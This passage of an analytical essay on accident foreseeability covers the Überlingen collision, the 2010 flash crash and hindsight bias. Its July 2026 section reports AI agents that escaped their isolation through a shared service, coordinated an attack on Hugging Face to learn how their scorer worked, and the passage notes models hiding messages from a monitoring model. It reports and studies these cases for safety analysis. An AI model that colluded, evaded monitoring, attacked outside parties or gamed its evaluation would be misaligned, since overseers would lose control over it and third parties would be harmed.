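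The TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate to advise one crew to climb and the other to descend. At the usual rate of 1,500 feet per minute each, the aircraft move 50 feet further apart every second. If both descend at that rate, the vertical distance between them does not change. TCAS therefore depends on the assumption that both crews will follow its advice, which can become false if a controller tells one of them to do the opposite. The Zurich controller could not see what TCAS had advised, because the advice went only to the pilots.

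This hazard had already been described. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after a controller mixed them up. One crew followed the controller's instruction to descend although TCAS advised a climb, and the other descended on TCAS's advice. A violent last-second manoeuvre avoided the collision but injured about 100 people. There had also been near misses in Europe in which one crew obeyed the controller and the other TCAS.

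Before the accident, the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol had already proposed changing the TCAS software to reverse its advice when one aircraft was moving the wrong way. Eurocontrol later calculated that the change would have prevented the collision if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the reversed advice and the Tupolev had kept descending.

Most of the people who knew about the conflict needed airlines and regulators to agree quickly that pilots must follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it, and to put the rule into every manual. They did not need a richer model. A study that counts safety requirements cannot show whether the students noticed this conflict, though checking their lists for it would have been a good test.

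### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down about 4 per cent, fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered nearly as fast. Kopetz and colleagues cite this "flash crash" as a striking phenomenon that people could not explain by looking at a system's components in isolation.

American regulators traced the sudden drop partly to a program a fund company was using to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This increased the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

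A simple model shows how such a rule can feed itself. Let $V_t$ be the number of contracts traded in minute $t$, and let $B$ be the number that people would have traded without the program. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to $m$ trades, including the first sale. Then

$$V_{t+1}=B+0.09\,m\,V_t .$$

The volume settles at about 1.8 times $B$ if $m$ is 5 and at ten times $B$ if $m$ is 10. If $m$ exceeds 11.1, the volume never settles, and the program sells more every minute until it runs out of contracts. The model leaves out prices and the traders' limits, so it does not reconstruct that afternoon. But it uses only the program's rule and the fact that traders resell what they buy, both of which people knew beforehand.

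Kirilenko and colleagues later used detailed records of the trades to conclude that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made the price swings worse. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader who had placed large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but researchers disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

The general danger behind the crash of 6 May 2010 had already been described. During the crash of October 1987, many investors used programs that sold more as prices fell, and the official inquiry explained how this selling drove prices down further. The 2010 rule tied sales to trading volume instead, so that version of the danger was probably derivable rather than described. Nobody could have predicted the date of the crash, but a safeguard did not depend on knowing it. An automatic rule at the futures exchange stopped trading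 for five seconds, and prices began to recover afterwards.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, could exploit software weaknesses. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages through a service OpenAI had given them for another purpose. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked it mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

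At first the service was what Kopetz and colleagues call a hidden channel, because agents that used it to install software unintentionally revealed their activity to others. The later messages do not fit the term because the agents sent them deliberately. A safety argument that treated each agent as isolated would have relied on a false assumption, even if all its claims about individual agents were correct.

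Seventeen months earlier, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had described this kind of danger in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They defined AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and warned that developers were testing systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact. They wrote that agents might work together to overcome their individual safeguards, or acquire dangerous capabilities and goals that no single agent had, and recommended testing groups of agents for such behaviour. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), published three months before the incident, repeated their main categories of risk.

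Hammond and colleagues also cited an experiment in which researchers asked one language model to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that another could read it while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 per cent, while the older GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. Unlike these models, which had been asked to communicate secretly, the agents in July 2026 started communicating without authorisation.

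How we classify the incident depends on how detailed a prediction we require. The possibility that agents would cooperate to get around safeguards had been described. The particular channel could probably have been worked out from the service's design, which METR understands was not intended to keep users' activity separate. An engineer who knew this could have asked whether one agent might leave information there for another, and given each agent its own copy of the service.

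The scale of the cooperation is harder to classify. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. Hammond and colleagues had discussed how similar agents might cooperate because each may expect a near-copy of itself to make the same choice. This may explain the cooperation, but nobody could have calculated from it that hundreds of agents would join in. To prevent the incident, however, engineers needed to know only that the channel existed, since closing it would have protected against a group of any size.

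METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and did not see all the activity. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They also did not examine some earlier incidents during training. If OpenAI had already seen agents using a channel like this one, the more specific hazard would count as described too.

### Why accidents look foreseeable afterwards

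Anyone who classifies accidents already knows how they ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published an experiment on what such knowledge does to people's judgement. Participants read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and judged from it how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group was not told how the war ended. Each of the other groups learnt that a different outcome had occurred. The table gives the average probability for each outcome:

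| Outcome | Judged without knowing the result | Judged by those told that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace treaty | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace treaty | 12% | 27% |

Every outcome seemed more likely to the people who believed it had happened. At most one outcome could be true, so the participants cannot all have been remembering real history. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without that knowledge, and they still overestimated what they would have foreseen. This tendency is called hindsight bias.

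Another problem is that accident investigators start from the accident and look for the facts that led to it. Suppose an airline receives 500 equally serious defect reports in a year, and one concerns the part that later breaks. The investigators will quote that report, and readers will wonder how anybody could have ignored it. But before the accident, treating it as urgent would have meant treating the other 499 as urgent too. To judge whether the airline should have acted, we need to know how many similar warnings came to nothing, which accident reports seldom include.

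The classifications in this section are open to the same criticism. The one for Überlingen is well supported, because the Japanese near miss and the proposed software change both came before the collision and concerned the same conflict. The formula for the 2010 crash is weaker evidence, because the important rule is easy to pick out once regulators have identified it. Hammond and colleagues list more than thirty forms that multi-agent risks can take, so many possible incidents would resemble something on the list. Their warning about testing agents in isolation is more convincing, because they identified a specific practice that developers could have changed.

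People can also have reasons to make an accident look less foreseeable than it was. In many legal systems, a company is liable for negligence only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A manager who calls an accident unforeseeable protects herself and her company, and a regulator who approved the design may also want to call it unforeseeable. These people often control the documents that would show whether anyone had warned of the danger, so an outsider may find no record of a real warning.

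Investigators who depend on a company's cooperation can feel some of this pressure too. METR took no payment for its work, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from its report. METR also says it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It still stands by its substantive conclusions. Other people gain when an accident looks foreseeable, including researchers who warned about it and inventors who claim their methods find such hazards.

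We cannot assume that these biases cancel out, because they affect different people and different documents. The fertilizer plant trial suggests a better approach. Somebody who knows about the accident gives the design documents, as they stood beforehand, to analysts who have not heard of it. If the analysts find the hazard, it was derivable, and their complete list shows how many other dangers looked just as serious. This is difficult after a famous disaster because every competent analyst has heard of it, so researchers would do better to use small incidents that never reached the news.
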